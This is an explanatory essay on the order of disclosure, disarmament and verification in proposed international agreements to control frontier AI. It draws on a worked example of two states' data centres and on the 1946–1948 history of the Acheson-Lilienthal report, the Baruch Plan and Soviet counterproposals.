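# Disclosure and Disarmament in Plans for International Control of Frontier AI: What Should Come First

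## The problem of order in an international control agreement

International control of a technology means that states accept limits, inspection or shared ownership for something each could otherwise build alone. Governments first tried to design such a system for nuclear energy in 1946, and failed. Researchers now propose international control for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They worry that companies and governments racing one another will build systems that humans cannot control, or that one state will use advanced AI to dominate the others.

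States cannot carry out an international control agreement all at once. They have to open sites to inspectors and switch off machines in stages, and some state has to go first at each stage. The order matters because the agreement can collapse partway through, leaving its members in whatever position they had reached.

The *leader* is the state with the most advanced capability when governments negotiate the agreement, at present the United States. A *laggard* is a state behind the leader whose consent the agreement needs, today chiefly China. The leader fears revealing its secrets or surrendering its advantage before anyone can check what the others are doing. The laggard fears opening its territory to inspectors, and perhaps closing its own programme, while the leader keeps its capability. Both fears are reasonable, and a step that eases one tends to worsen the other.

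### Two states and fourteen data centres

Suppose State A has ten data centres able to train the most advanced AI models, and State B has four. They sign an agreement under which both will eventually stop running such centres on their own account.

Moving to international control takes several different acts. *Disclosure* means revealing knowledge, inventories or sites to other states or to an international body. For example, state B gives the addresses of its four centres. *Disarmament* means giving up a capability by destroying it, shutting it down or limiting it. *Handover* means moving facilities, chips, models or knowledge from national to international or joint control. If state A hands over a centre, the centre keeps working, but A no longer decides alone what it does. *Retained capability* is whatever the agreement lets a state keep under its own control during the transition. *Verification*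 means checking, by inspection, instruments or intelligence, that declarations are true and that states are following the rules. *Breakout* means leaving the agreement, or secretly violating it, to gain a decisive advantage.

Now let the agreement collapse halfway.

| Order of steps | Working centres at the collapse | Who has lost ground |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | A 10, B 4 | Nobody |
| Leader last: B closes its centres before A begins | A 10, B 0 | B |
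| Leader first: A closes its centres before B begins | A 0, B 4 | A |
| In step: each closes half | A 5, B 2 | Neither, in proportion |
| In step, but B has hidden three more centres | A 5, B 5 | A |

If A, the leader, disarms last, B ends up weaker than if it had never signed, and A also knows where B's facilities are. If A disarms first, it gives up its lead while B still has all four of its centres. Disarming in step works as long as both declarations are honest. But suppose B declared four centres and had seven. At the start, the three hidden centres hardly matter, because A is ahead by ten to seven. Halfway through, each state has five. At the end, A has none and B has three, which are now decisive because A has disarmed, even though B added no machines.

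Verification therefore has to become more accurate as disarmament proceeds. Finding three hidden centres in a large country takes far more intrusion than visiting four declared ones, and A will want that intrusion early, before it has given up much. B would then open itself to A's inspectors when A is strongest. Inspection strong enough to prove compliance may expose the inspected state to harm, a problem known as the *transparency-security trade-off*.

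Counting centres leaves out time. The *response window* is the time a state has to detect a breakout and respond before the other side gains a decisive advantage. Suppose B would need six months after a breakout to gain that advantage, and A has switched off its centres but can restart them in two. A is safe if it detects the breakout within four months. If A has instead scrapped its chips and needs a year to replace them, even instant detection comes too late. A will therefore prefer to switch its centres off and keep the chips. But B will see little difference between ten idle centres and ten running ones, because A can restart them in two months.

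Major powers seem to prefer agreements that will not leave them at a decisive disadvantage if someone suddenly breaks them, as Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) observe in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*. This preference, they argue, explains why treaties against the spread of weapons are easier to get than treaties limiting the great powers themselves, because once nine states have the bomb, one more shifts the balance of power only a little, whereas the first bomb transformed it. They also find no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. In their account, a state that does not know whether it will win a race has reason to limit the race and protect the losers, but it may become less willing to accept limits as it grows surer of winning.

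### What internationalizing frontier AI could mean

The mildest kind of control agreement leaves AI projects to individual countries but limits them. The most detailed draft of this kind is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. The paper proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. By the paper's figures, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the proposed maximum. Any cluster more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together were worth about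 $500,000 in 2025, would have to be housed in a monitored facility. The coalition would also restrict research into better algorithms.

The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues involves disclosure and disarmament but very little handover. Even so, they concede that it would give up the American lead and that verification might leak sensitive information. They accept both drawbacks because they think the race itself is worse.

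Another possibility is a club of leading states, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The members would keep the technology, agree on norms for its use, and deny it to other states, which would get access to its benefits in return. Emery‑Xu and colleagues think such a regime may be the necessary foundation for AI governance, mainly because it requires so little of powerful states. Letting members keep what they have would settle the question of order between members and outsiders, but not between two members that are racing each other.

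The most centralised option is what Emery-Xu and colleagues call an International Monopoly, in which a single body controls the most advanced AI. States could create one by jointly owning large data centres, jointly owning the models, or moving all research into one organisation. This body would need less invasive monitoring of everyone else because it could rely on its technological lead to discourage rivals. However, states would have to give up sovereignty, and the transition would be harder. If the agreement collapsed, the host state would be left holding the jointly owned machines, whereas under national limits each state would keep its own buildings and staff.

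### What states can count, copy and return

The five inputs that matter most for control are chips, data centres, model weights (the numbers learned in training that make up a model), algorithms and skilled staff. Chips, data centres and their power supply together make up *compute*. The five inputs behave very differently once they leave their owner's possession.

| Input | Can inspectors count it? | Can someone copy it? | Can the owner get it back? |
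|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes, with effort | Only with a rare and costly industry | Yes |
| Data centres | Yes | Only by building another | Yes, if the owner still holds the site |
| Model weights | Poorly | Yes, like any file | No |
| Algorithms | No | Yes | No |
| Skilled staff | Yes, as people | No, but they can teach | Yes, but what they taught stays behind |

An international agreement can best control frontier AI through chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of them and they are expensive, specialised and produced through a narrow supply chain. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. Scher and colleagues propose finding existing stocks through supply-chain records, power consumption, intelligence work, challenge inspections and whistleblowers. This is laborious, and nobody has yet done it for a whole country.

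Weights and algorithms cannot be controlled in the same way because they are easy to copy. When the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing office, examined a Chinese model for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), staff downloaded the weights from a public website and ran the model on their own servers. The developer had chosen to publish those weights, but a thief or a former treaty partner would also end up with a working copy.

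A developer can copy a model without its weights through *distillation*, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts it cites also offer other explanations for China's progress. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if distillation, stolen weights or copied algorithms could give China most of it overnight.

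The last column of the table matters most for the order of steps. A leader that lends chips to a joint facility on its own soil can take them back after a collapse, though this would do some diplomatic damage, but it cannot take back weights or training methods it has shared, because the other side keeps its copy. Disclosing knowledge also means handing it over. A government can reveal how many chips it has and still own them all, but it cannot explain a training method to a rival and keep the advantage the method gave. A simple rule such as "disclose first, disarm later" would therefore require the leader to give up little if it covered chips, and a great deal if it covered algorithms.

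### The gap in late 2026

The United States leads, China is less than a year behind, and other states are further back. *America and China*, a November essay by Dan Wang in Freedom Frequency, puts American laboratories six to nine months ahead, with roughly seven times China's compute; Parrack estimates nine times. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. Some comparisons show almost no gap. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reported a 2.7% difference between the best models. Harder tests show a larger gap. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, described in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. Scher and colleagues estimate that the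 next country after China is perhaps a couple of years behind. But any government with enough chips can run published models, which Epoch AI found were only four months behind the best closed ones in the first part of 2026.

These figures describe two leads. The lead in models is short and easy to close by copying, while the lead in compute is large, physical and slow to close. An agreement that froze models where they stand would make the United States give up a few months, and one that equalised compute would make it give up far more. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) points out that the lead in months is a poor guide to what would happen if the United States slowed down. Part of China's capability is developed domestically, and part derives from American models, smuggled chips and espionage. If the derived part is large, an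 American pause would slow China too. If it is small, China would continue at nearly its old speed, and the American response window would shrink each month.

### Two readings of 1946

The nuclear negotiators of 1946 faced the same problem, but the gap between the two sides was wider because only one had the bomb. The American proposal, the Baruch Plan, would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, and the United States would have given up its weapons only after controls were working. Historians and AI researchers explain the plan's failure in two main ways.

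One explanation for the Baruch Plan's failure is that nobody in the 1940s could inspect a country the size of the Soviet Union well enough to be sure that it was hiding nothing, so no American government could safely give up its bombs, whatever the timetable. Another is that the American monopoly made the plan unacceptable to the Soviet Union, which would have had to accept control over its own programme while the United States stayed armed and could influence how long that lasted. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI, and the monopoly explanation is prominent among them. Boudreaux and colleagues, for example, conclude that Moscow rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Zaidi and Dafoe, also in the review, attribute the failure to Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, secrecy and American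 domestic politics, so these two explanations may be incomplete.

The two explanations lead to different advice. If the obstacle was a lack of inspection capacity, a workable inspection scheme should have moved the Americans to name a date for giving up their bombs, and better instruments today would remove much of the difficulty for AI. If the obstacle was the American monopoly, Moscow would have refused to sign even with flawless inspection, because inspectors could only have confirmed that the United States still had the bomb and the Soviet Union did not.

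## The American timetable of 1946

American officials promised to proceed by stages before they had a plan. In November 1945 President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada called for a United Nations commission on atomic energy that would work "by separate stages", each building the confidence needed for the next. The Soviet Union accepted the same wording at a conference in Moscow that December. Wu (1972) explains in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, that the Soviet Union did so mainly because the Western powers agreed in return to tie the commission closely to the UN Security Council, where it had a veto.

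Taken literally, the phrase described how a commission would organise its work, not what would happen to bombs or factories. Senator Arthur Vandenberg wanted this clarified, and Secretary of State James Byrnes then insisted that the control body itself would be set up in stages, arranged to keep a balance of security among its members. An American admiral recalled the episode at a planning session recorded in the Department of State's *Notes of a Meeting* (1946).

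### An international monopoly on dangerous work

In January 1946 Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out what controls and safeguards the United States needed. Its other members were Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had organised wartime science for the government; General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project that built the bomb; and the lawyer John McCloy. The committee handed the drafting to five consultants. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency, chaired them, and three others were executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. The fifth, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a short history, he did most to shape the result.

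Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) worked for seven weeks on *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. Only the Authority would mine uranium, run the plants that turned it into bomb material, and do research on explosives. Nations could do safer work, such as most research and running certain power reactors, under licence and light inspection.

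The consultants gave the Authority this monopoly because they had concluded that inspection alone "holds no promise of adequate security". Under the monopoly, any dangerous plant run by a nation would clearly be a violation, so inspectors would not have to judge its purpose, as they would if nations could lawfully run such plants.

The Authority would also spread its plants and stockpiles around the world. The consultants did not think it could defend a plant against the country it stood in, so they relied on balance. If a government seized the plants on its soil, its rivals would have similar plants on theirs. The consultants estimated in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that the seizing state would then need a year or more to make enough weapons to affect a war. That year was the response window, which the whole design served to protect. But this was the plan for the finished system, and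 in 1946 all the plants were in the United States.

### What the plan fixed and what it left to bargaining

The consultants dealt with the transition in Section IV, the last part of the report. They divided it at the ratification of a charter, before which there would be only talks at the United Nations. After ratification, an Authority would have an enormous amount to do, and the charter would probably prescribe the order.

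They argued that the plan could work only if some steps came in a particular order. Other delegations needed enough theory to understand what they were discussing. The Authority had to control raw materials before it did anything else of importance. It needed its own laboratories early, because it could not supervise a technology it did not understand. Whenever it moved into a new field, it had to receive everything the members knew about that field, early enough to plan. Governments that agreed on a sequence of operations would therefore also be setting a minimum rate of disclosure.

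All the other steps could follow many different schedules, each eventually leading to a working system. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* said the choice among them might be "decisive for the acceptability of the international controls" but would not affect whether the controls worked, so it left the choice to negotiators. They could set waiting periods of a fixed number of years or make one step depend on another. For instance, the Authority might have to certify that it had a satisfactory hold on raw materials before it took on certain other functions.

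What makes this division so important is where the American assets fell. The consultants listed the ones whose closure or transfer negotiators would have to schedule:

- the country's supplies of raw material
- the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which made the explosive material for bombs
- the stockpile of that material
- the bombs themselves
- the bomb plant and laboratory at Los Alamos.

Apart from bringing raw materials under control, the plan set almost no schedule for the United States to give any of this up. The consultants said only that the country could not delay losing its monopoly indefinitely.

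Timing and workability probably could not be kept so separate. If the agreed schedule had left the bombs in American hands for ten years, every other government would have had reason throughout that time to keep a secret programme going, and the Authority existed to prevent such programmes. The consultants came close to admitting this in an earlier chapter, where they wrote that as long as Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos were all in the United States, other nations had no security except America's peaceful intentions or secret atomic projects of their own. The schedule would have determined how long that remained true.

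### Science first, the bomb last

In a letter printed at the front of the report by Barnard and colleagues, Acheson's committee set out the sequence more concretely than the consultants had, with knowledge and physical control moving in parallel.

| Point in the transition | What the United States discloses | What the Authority takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Talks at the United Nations | Enough theory to judge whether the plan could work | Nothing |
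| Governments set up the Authority | Most of the remaining science, and what it knows about raw materials | Raw materials |
| The Authority is ready for industrial production | Know-how for running the plants | Production plants |
| The Authority is ready for research on explosives | How to build a bomb | Explosives |

Raw materials came first because nobody can make a bomb without uranium, and the Authority could not guard against hidden mines until it knew where the ore was. The consultants expected a reliable geological survey to be a major technical problem. It would also be a political one, because it would bring the Authority "face to face with the problem of access". To survey the world's uranium, the Authority would have to send people into the Soviet Union while American bombs and plants were still under American control. The consultants thought it might also need to keep interim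 accounts of what the American production plants were doing, so the United States might have to disclose something at this stage too. The charter could meanwhile limit the Authority's freedom to move raw materials between countries.

The American military did not want even this much. Early in 1946 the Joint Chiefs of Staff advised that the United States should not exchange information on raw materials for the present, and should disclose no specialised technology until it had a satisfactory answer to the problem of controls. The consultants replied, in effect, that controls could never start on those terms. They warned that the Authority might never come into existence if the United States released information too cautiously.

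The consultants used an existing classification to decide how much to reveal during the talks. In December 1945 seven scientists, including Oppenheimer, had sorted the Manhattan Project's secrets for the army. One class held facts the government should publish at once, mostly general science and uncritical technical information. Another held important theoretical knowledge that it should release eventually, because secrecy was holding back American research. The last class covered weapons manufacture and the design and operation of the plants, which the scientists wanted kept secret until there was effective international control. The consultants compared these lists with what foreign delegations would need to know. Much of the information the delegations needed was already public or due for immediate release. The rest came to about a third of the items in the class for eventual release,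 and nothing in the weapons class. The opening disclosures therefore consisted of information that American scientists had already recommended publishing, with or without a treaty.

### Why the United States would stay ahead

The consultants acknowledged that theory could help a rival skip approaches that would not work, settle design features earlier, and carry out some steps at the same time instead of one after another. They thought this might save a year or so, or possibly nothing, and said that no one could give a reliable figure without knowing how far the rival had already got. Acheson's committee was a little more definite. It said that if a nation had the industry, scientists and ore to build a bomb in five years, the first disclosures might shorten that by as much as a year, but that they would make no appreciable difference over a longer programme. The consultants also wrote that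 a government acting in bad faith could use the information to arm, and that any workable scheme of international control ran this risk.

They accepted it because the monopoly was going to end anyway, though estimates of when varied. Bush and Conant had expected the American and British lead to last three or four years. The Joint Chiefs thought another great power would need five to seven years if it could get specialised machinery from abroad, and fifteen to twenty if it could not. The consultants estimated five to twenty years. The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb in 1949.

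The consultants' main argument for safety was that the American lead rested more on material things than on secrets, and would rest "less and less" on "keeping nations and individuals ignorant." Talking to foreign delegates would not move any bombs or bomb material out of the country. It also could not pass on the experience of the people who had run the plants, which the consultants counted as a large part of the American advantage. If the agreement collapsed at any point in the transition, the plants would still be on American soil and the United States could take them over.

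This argument was sound for uranium because a government that learned how to build a plutonium plant still had to build one, and the consultants were confident that this would take years. The argument would also apply to AI chips, but not to model weights, which are easily copied.

From Moscow's point of view, the same argument meant that the Soviet Union would be at a disadvantage throughout the transition. The consultants had been reluctant to write it, and they wrote it for an American audience.

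### The quarrel over writing it down

In their first draft, the consultants said almost nothing about a timetable except that a survey of raw materials had to come first. They saw their job as designing a system that would work. Acheson's committee read the draft in early March and would not accept the lack of a timetable.

In Wu's account of the dispute, the members had different reasons. Bush worried that introducing control in one step would give the Soviet Union a military advantage. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home and now depended on the bomb to offset the large land forces the Soviets had kept. But Bush also wanted the stages to be clear enough for other countries to accept the plan, perhaps because a definite schedule would persuade them that the United States intended to give up its monopoly.

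Acheson saw the early stages as a test of good faith. The organisation would move to the next phase only if every government had kept the rules in the current one. He also expected crises with the Soviet Union over matters unrelated to atomic energy, any of which might wreck the scheme halfway, and he did not want the United States to have given up its lead by then. He and Conant both thought the finished system would mainly warn the world that somebody was building a bomb, and leave the world to respond. On that view, the United States had to remain able to respond while the system was being set up.

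Groves wanted the most explicit schedule of all. He wanted to show "where the American people would come out if someone suddenly doublecrossed them."

The consultants were not naive about the Soviet Union, and they agreed that control had to arrive in orderly steps. But they objected on tactical grounds to a schedule written in Washington. They thought it would signal distrust before the talks had begun and make the plan look American, which might turn others against it. They preferred to let the stages emerge from the negotiations. Lilienthal also questioned whether his group was competent to settle such matters. They eventually gave way, partly because someone else would write the section if they refused. The two groups agreed that the section should discuss the stages only speculatively, to give the report "the ring of reasonableness".

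Groves had asked for a schedule that showed where Americans would stand after a betrayal, but he got only a general assurance that they would stand well. The consultants, who had hoped not to advertise distrust, published several pages on how the United States would keep its advantage if others cheated. Section IV set no date for that advantage to end, although a date might have made those pages easier for a foreign government to accept.

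Oppenheimer privately expected less than the report's tone suggests. Hancock's *Memorandum of Conversation* records Oppenheimer saying in April that the proposed system was entirely incompatible with the Soviet one. He thought the United States should make an honourable offer to find out whether Moscow would cooperate. Acheson had a similar idea of testing Moscow, but through the stages rather than the offer itself.

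Acheson's committee deliberately left open the most sensitive date, when the United States would stop making bombs. In the letter sent with the report, the committee explained that the plan required this "at some stage", but not as soon as the United States proposed the plan or the Authority began work. The American government would choose the stage under its own constitutional procedures and in light of the world situation. Strictly speaking, the committee did not assign the end of American bomb production to international negotiation.

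### What Baruch added

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, to present the American case at the United Nations. Baruch kept the Authority, its monopoly on dangerous work and the priority for raw materials, but he thought the plan lacked punishment for violations.

Baruch's delegation regarded the consultants' scheme as little more than a warning device. Lilienthal agreed that it was a warning device, and he and Acheson answered that absolute security was unattainable. John Hancock, Baruch's colleague and the author of the April memorandum, did not trust a warning to prompt action. Oppenheimer had told him that Americans would act quickly if some nation broke the rules. Hancock remembered that everyone had known before the war that Germany and Japan were rearming, yet the other powers had not even prepared. He doubted that the United States would launch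 an atomic attack because a foreign government had started a forbidden programme.

Acheson's committee and the consultants unanimously opposed writing penalties into the plan, apparently because they thought penalties were politically unworkable at the time. Baruch pressed Byrnes for them anyway and eventually got Truman's approval. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his speech of 14 June, called for swift and certain penalties for five offences: possessing or using a bomb illegally, possessing or separating material suitable for one, seizing the Authority's property, wilfully interfering with its work, and running dangerous projects without its licence.

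This raised the problem of the veto. Under the UN Charter, any of the five great powers could block action by the Security Council, including action against itself. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", Baruch told the delegates. His reason was that a debate in the Security Council could use up all the time available to respond. He thought a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but a country that seized an Authority plant might need only twelve months, or much less if it had prepared in secret.

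Baruch's demand for an exception to the veto reversed American policy. During the negotiations over the UN Charter, the United States had strongly supported the veto because it would not let an international body order American forces into action without its consent. The Soviet Union fought hard against the exception.

Baruch also changed the terms on which the United States would disarm, though this attracted less notice. He was clearer than Acheson's committee about what would happen once an adequate system of control was working: manufacture of bombs would stop, the United States would dispose of its existing bombs under the terms of the treaty, and the Authority would have full knowledge of how to produce atomic energy. But he added a condition that the consultants had never set, that governments must first agree on punishments for violations. A state that rejected the penalties, or wanted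 to keep its veto over them, would therefore also delay American disarmament.

Baruch did not say in the speech when the control system would count as adequate, or who would decide. He told the delegates that the charter should either fix the stages or provide some means of moving between them. Further disclosures would follow ratification, and the United States would yield control of its facilities "to the extent required by each stage". Wu finds that the speech and the American memoranda that followed developed the idea of stages no further than the consultants had. One memorandum did propose that the charter should state when, and on what conditions, national possession of atomic weapons would become illegal, but it did not suggest a date or address when the existing bombs would be disposed of.

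### Still no date in August

The Americans had not settled the matter among themselves either. Truman wrote to Baruch in July that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that the rest of the world could not arm against it. On 22 August Baruch's delegation met the American officers assigned to the UN's Military Staff Committee, a body of great-power military representatives that advised the Security Council. Hancock expected to need specific proposals on stages within three or four weeks. The meeting notes, published by the Department of State, show that the participants still disagreed widely.

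Admiral Turner pointed out that the United States had made no definite commitment to destroy its bombs. It had proposed only to dispose of them, at a late stage, under a treaty that did not exist. The public seemed to believe otherwise, and he thought this might be dangerous. As General Ridgway understood the policy, the United States would dispose of its bombs only after every nation had proved its good faith through every stage. Hancock replied that the United States could not decide this alone, and that the treaty would have to state exactly what conditions members had to meet and who would judge whether they had.

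General Kenney suggested that the Military Staff Committee should be the judge. He saw an advantage in this because the committee reported to the Security Council, where the United States would keep its veto. Ferdinand Eberstadt, one of Baruch's closest advisers, thought this was a very good idea, at least for certain kinds of conditions. Members of Baruch's team were considering a veto that would let the United States delay its own disarmament, two months after he had said publicly that no veto should protect a violator.

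The advisers had not even agreed that the bombs should be eliminated. Kenney wanted the United States to hold a stockpile in trust for the Security Council. Eberstadt doubted that other nations would accept this, and sketched a plan in which the Americans would first hold the bombs as trustees, then pass them to a United Nations force, and the bombs would finally be destroyed. Another adviser observed that if nobody had bombs, a violator would have to build one first, which would give everyone else more warning. But General Lemnitzer feared that in a world without bombs, the first government to cheat would gain the most.

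Only Groves estimated how long the transition would take. He said it would take at least five years, even if the stages overlapped. Acheson's committee had used the same figure for the time a well-equipped nation would need to build a bomb from scratch, or four years with the first American disclosures, though it seriously doubted that any nation could move so fast. On those estimates, a government with the means to build a bomb could have signed the agreement, fully complied with it, and still faced an American arsenal when it might otherwise have had its own.

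## The Soviet order and the talks to 1949

On 19 June 1946, five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet ambassador Andrei Gromyko proposed a much shorter plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, which consisted of the eleven states on the Security Council and Canada. Under his draft convention, every signatory would promise never to use atomic weapons, stop making and storing them, and destroy all its stocks, finished or unfinished. Signatories would have three months from the day the convention came into force to destroy their stocks, according to the text he later read into the record of the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948). Within six months, each state would also have to pass laws that punished violators severely.

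Only the United States had any bombs to destroy. It had about half a dozen in mid-1946, according to *A forerunner of the NPT?* (1986) by Goldschmidt, a chemist who advised the French delegation. He calls the draft tantamount to unilateral American disarmament because it contained no international inspection. Each government would police itself through its own courts, and it could pass the necessary laws three months after the Americans had destroyed their last bomb.

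The draft banned weapons, but it would still have let the United States keep its plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford and make the same material there for peaceful use. If the agreement had collapsed after three months, American engineers could have started building bombs again fairly quickly. However, the American government would not have known how far the Soviet programme had got, because no inspector would have had the right to look.

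The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, objected in July that bans on other weapons had not stopped countries from holding large stocks of them before and during the war. According to the Otago Daily Times' *Soviet's Proposal* (1946), he saw little reason to expect better from a ban alone on atomic bombs. Gromyko answered that anyone could raise this objection against any treaty, and governments signed treaties all the same. A state can usually survive a broken treaty and respond to it, but the Americans feared that a hidden bomb programme would leave them no time to respond.

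### The case against the American order

Gromyko gave his fullest defence of the Soviet order to the UN Security Council in June 1948. He argued that the ban had to come first because control was only a means of enforcing it: "Before you control anything you must decide for what purpose". This shows that a treaty needs a ban, but not that the ban has to take effect before inspectors arrive. Governments can agree to a ban in the first article of a treaty and schedule it to take effect in the last stage.

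Gromyko's complaint about dates was stronger. The Americans had a detailed programme for controlling uranium sources, which meant sending people into the Soviet Union early. They had no date for inspecting the plants that turned uranium into bomb material, and the only such plants of industrial size were American. "Are raw materials more dangerous than, for example, the atomic bomb?" he asked. He thought the American sequence would restrict other countries' freedom of action while the United States kept its own.

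The danger of hidden mines explains why the uranium survey had to begin early, but not why inspection at Hanford had to wait. In 1947 the Soviet delegation proposed that control should cover every existing plant making nuclear fuel as soon as the convention took effect. It then accepted two amendments from other delegations, one requiring the control agency to exist before inspection began and the other bringing mines and plants under control at the same time.

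By Gromyko's account, the Americans still opposed the proposal, saying that the stages were a separate question which the commission could settle later, without saying when. Gromyko was not a neutral witness, and much of his speech was about the supposed designs of American bankers. But the proposal would have tested whether the United States would accept inspectors as early as it wanted the Soviet Union to.

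### The veto

The Soviet Union had made the veto a major condition of joining the United Nations, and Baruch was asking it to accept an exception. Gromyko replied that only the Security Council could impose sanctions. He argued that if an international control agency could impose them too, it would act by simple majority "at the dictation of the United States representatives". He told the Security Council that anyone who expected Moscow to accept this had lost "all sense of reality".

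The voting gave him some grounds for this fear. The Atomic Energy Commission decided by majority, and the Soviet Union could normally count on only one vote besides its own. Majority rule seemed impartial, but it would have left the Soviet Union permanently outvoted.

Gromyko denied that he wanted to protect violators. His draft treated any violation as a grave crime against humanity, and he had also proposed a committee to work out sanctions, but the Americans rejected the proposal. The Security Council would still have had to apply the sanctions, and the United States and the Soviet Union could each have vetoed any against themselves. The Soviet scheme could therefore have been enforced only against countries without a veto, such as Belgium.

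The majority wanted to remove the veto from the agency's daily work and from the punishment of violators. Yet the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) also noted that a grave enough violation might give other states the right to defend themselves under Article 51 of the UN Charter. States could use that right without a Security Council vote, so the United States could have responded on its own even if a veto had blocked collective sanctions. The exception to the veto that Baruch wanted was probably worth less to American security than his effort to get it suggests.

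### The vote of December 1946

The Soviet position on inspection changed during the first six months of the talks. At the start of August, Gromyko was still telling the commission that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. *Atomic Energy Control*, a newspaper article of the time, reported him as saying that no inspection could guarantee peace and that the only real guarantee was cooperation among nations. On 14 December the Soviet Union joined a unanimous General Assembly resolution that called for a ban on atomic weapons and for inspection to protect states that kept the rules.

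The resolution did not settle which should come first. It was also ambiguous about the veto, because it placed the control system "within the framework of the Security Council" while letting the controlling bodies take their powers from a separate treaty. Both sides could later claim that it supported them.

By then Baruch was pressing for a decision. The commission had agreed in November to report by the end of the year, when its membership would change, and Baruch had submitted his proposed findings on 5 December. Goldschmidt writes that Baruch wanted to force the Soviets to take a clear stand. The Soviet delegate declined to discuss the draft. The Polish delegate argued that a report would do no good until the great powers had agreed on principles.

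On 30 December the commission approved the report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) records in its reprint of the text. The commission sent it to the Security Council the next day. (Wu dates it a year too late.)

The majority agreed that any system needed a ban, but concluded that a ban "standing alone, would fail". It also presented its recommendations as an inseparable package, so the Soviet Union could not accept the ban and postpone the question of the veto, and the United States would not have to give up its bombs under a treaty that contained only the ban. Baruch won the vote, but the Soviet Union was no closer to signing, and he resigned soon afterwards.

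### A condition instead of a date

The commission's report had one paragraph on the order of steps. The treaty would cover the whole programme and include a schedule for completing the transition "step by step, in an orderly and agreed sequence". The commission would supervise the process and decide when one stage had ended and the next could begin. The transition was to be as fast as possible "with safety and equity to all".

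The treaty would also provide for "the disposal of any existing stocks of atomic weapons", but the UN Atomic Energy Commission did not assign this to any stage. In effect, the bombs would be disposed of once the safeguards made everyone secure.

The majority had practical reasons for not naming a date. It had not yet decided exactly what the agency would do, so it could hardly say how long the agency would need to recruit staff, survey the world's uranium and take over plants. The commission listed the transition among the questions it still had to study. A fixed date would also have obliged the United States to disarm even if inspectors were still waiting for permission to enter the Soviet Union. Experts from Britain, Canada, China and France later called it "completely unrealistic to expect any nation to renounce atomic weapons" without assurance that nobody else could make them.

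But the value of a condition depends on who judges whether states have met it. The commission would decide when each stage was over, and ten of its twelve members had just voted for the American principles. In theory, a majority could have declared the safeguards adequate while the Americans still had doubts, and the United States would have had no veto of the kind that Baruch's advisers had discussed in August. The Soviet Union had little reason to rely on this.

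The commission never filled the gap. Its second report, in September 1947, described in great detail the agency's powers over research, mines, fuel and inspection. Gromyko complained in 1948 that neither this report nor the third, which followed in May, set time limits for introducing control.

### The inspection offer of June 1947

In March 1947 the Security Council told the commission to continue its work and prepare a draft treaty. On 11 June Gromyko presented what Goldschmidt considered the first Soviet plan worthy of the name. Earlier that month Gromyko had called the majority's ideas about ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable", and his own plan left every mine and plant in national hands. But it provided for an International Control Commission with its own inspectors from many countries. The inspectors could enter declared mines, plants and stores, weigh and analyse materials,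 check the accounts and demand explanations.

| | Soviet proposals of June 1947 | Majority plan |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium once mined, and nuclear fuel | States own it | The agency owns it |
| Plants that make bomb material | States run them and inspectors visit periodically | The agency owns and runs them |
| Undeclared sites | Inspectors investigate when they suspect a violation | The agency has broad rights to search, including surveys from the air |
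| Violations | Inspectors report to the Security Council, where the veto applies | No veto protects a violator |
| American bombs | The ban is in force before governments conclude the control convention | The United States gives them up at a stage not yet fixed |

The offer went well beyond the self-policing proposed in 1946. It covered uranium mines, which today's standard inspections still largely leave out, and it would have applied to the Soviet Union itself. The day after Gromyko presented it, Goldschmidt wrote to colleagues in Paris that the chance of a general agreement had risen from one in ten thousand to perhaps one in fifty.

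Gromyko ruled out stationing inspectors permanently at a plant, because he thought that would amount to managing it. He also still required governments to sign the ban and bring it into force before they concluded the convention that created the inspectorate. If the three-month deadline of 1946 still applied, the United States might have destroyed its bombs while diplomats were still arguing over what inspectors could see. If the talks had then failed, the ban would have remained in force without any inspection.

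The majority took ten months to reject the proposals but devoted only a few meetings to them. The British delegate sent Gromyko a written list of questions, and experts from four countries, including Goldschmidt, drafted a joint reply. They objected that the plan offered no way to prevent governments from diverting material or to find secret plants, and did not provide for prompt enforcement. The majority adopted the experts' conclusions on 5 April 1948 by nine votes to two.

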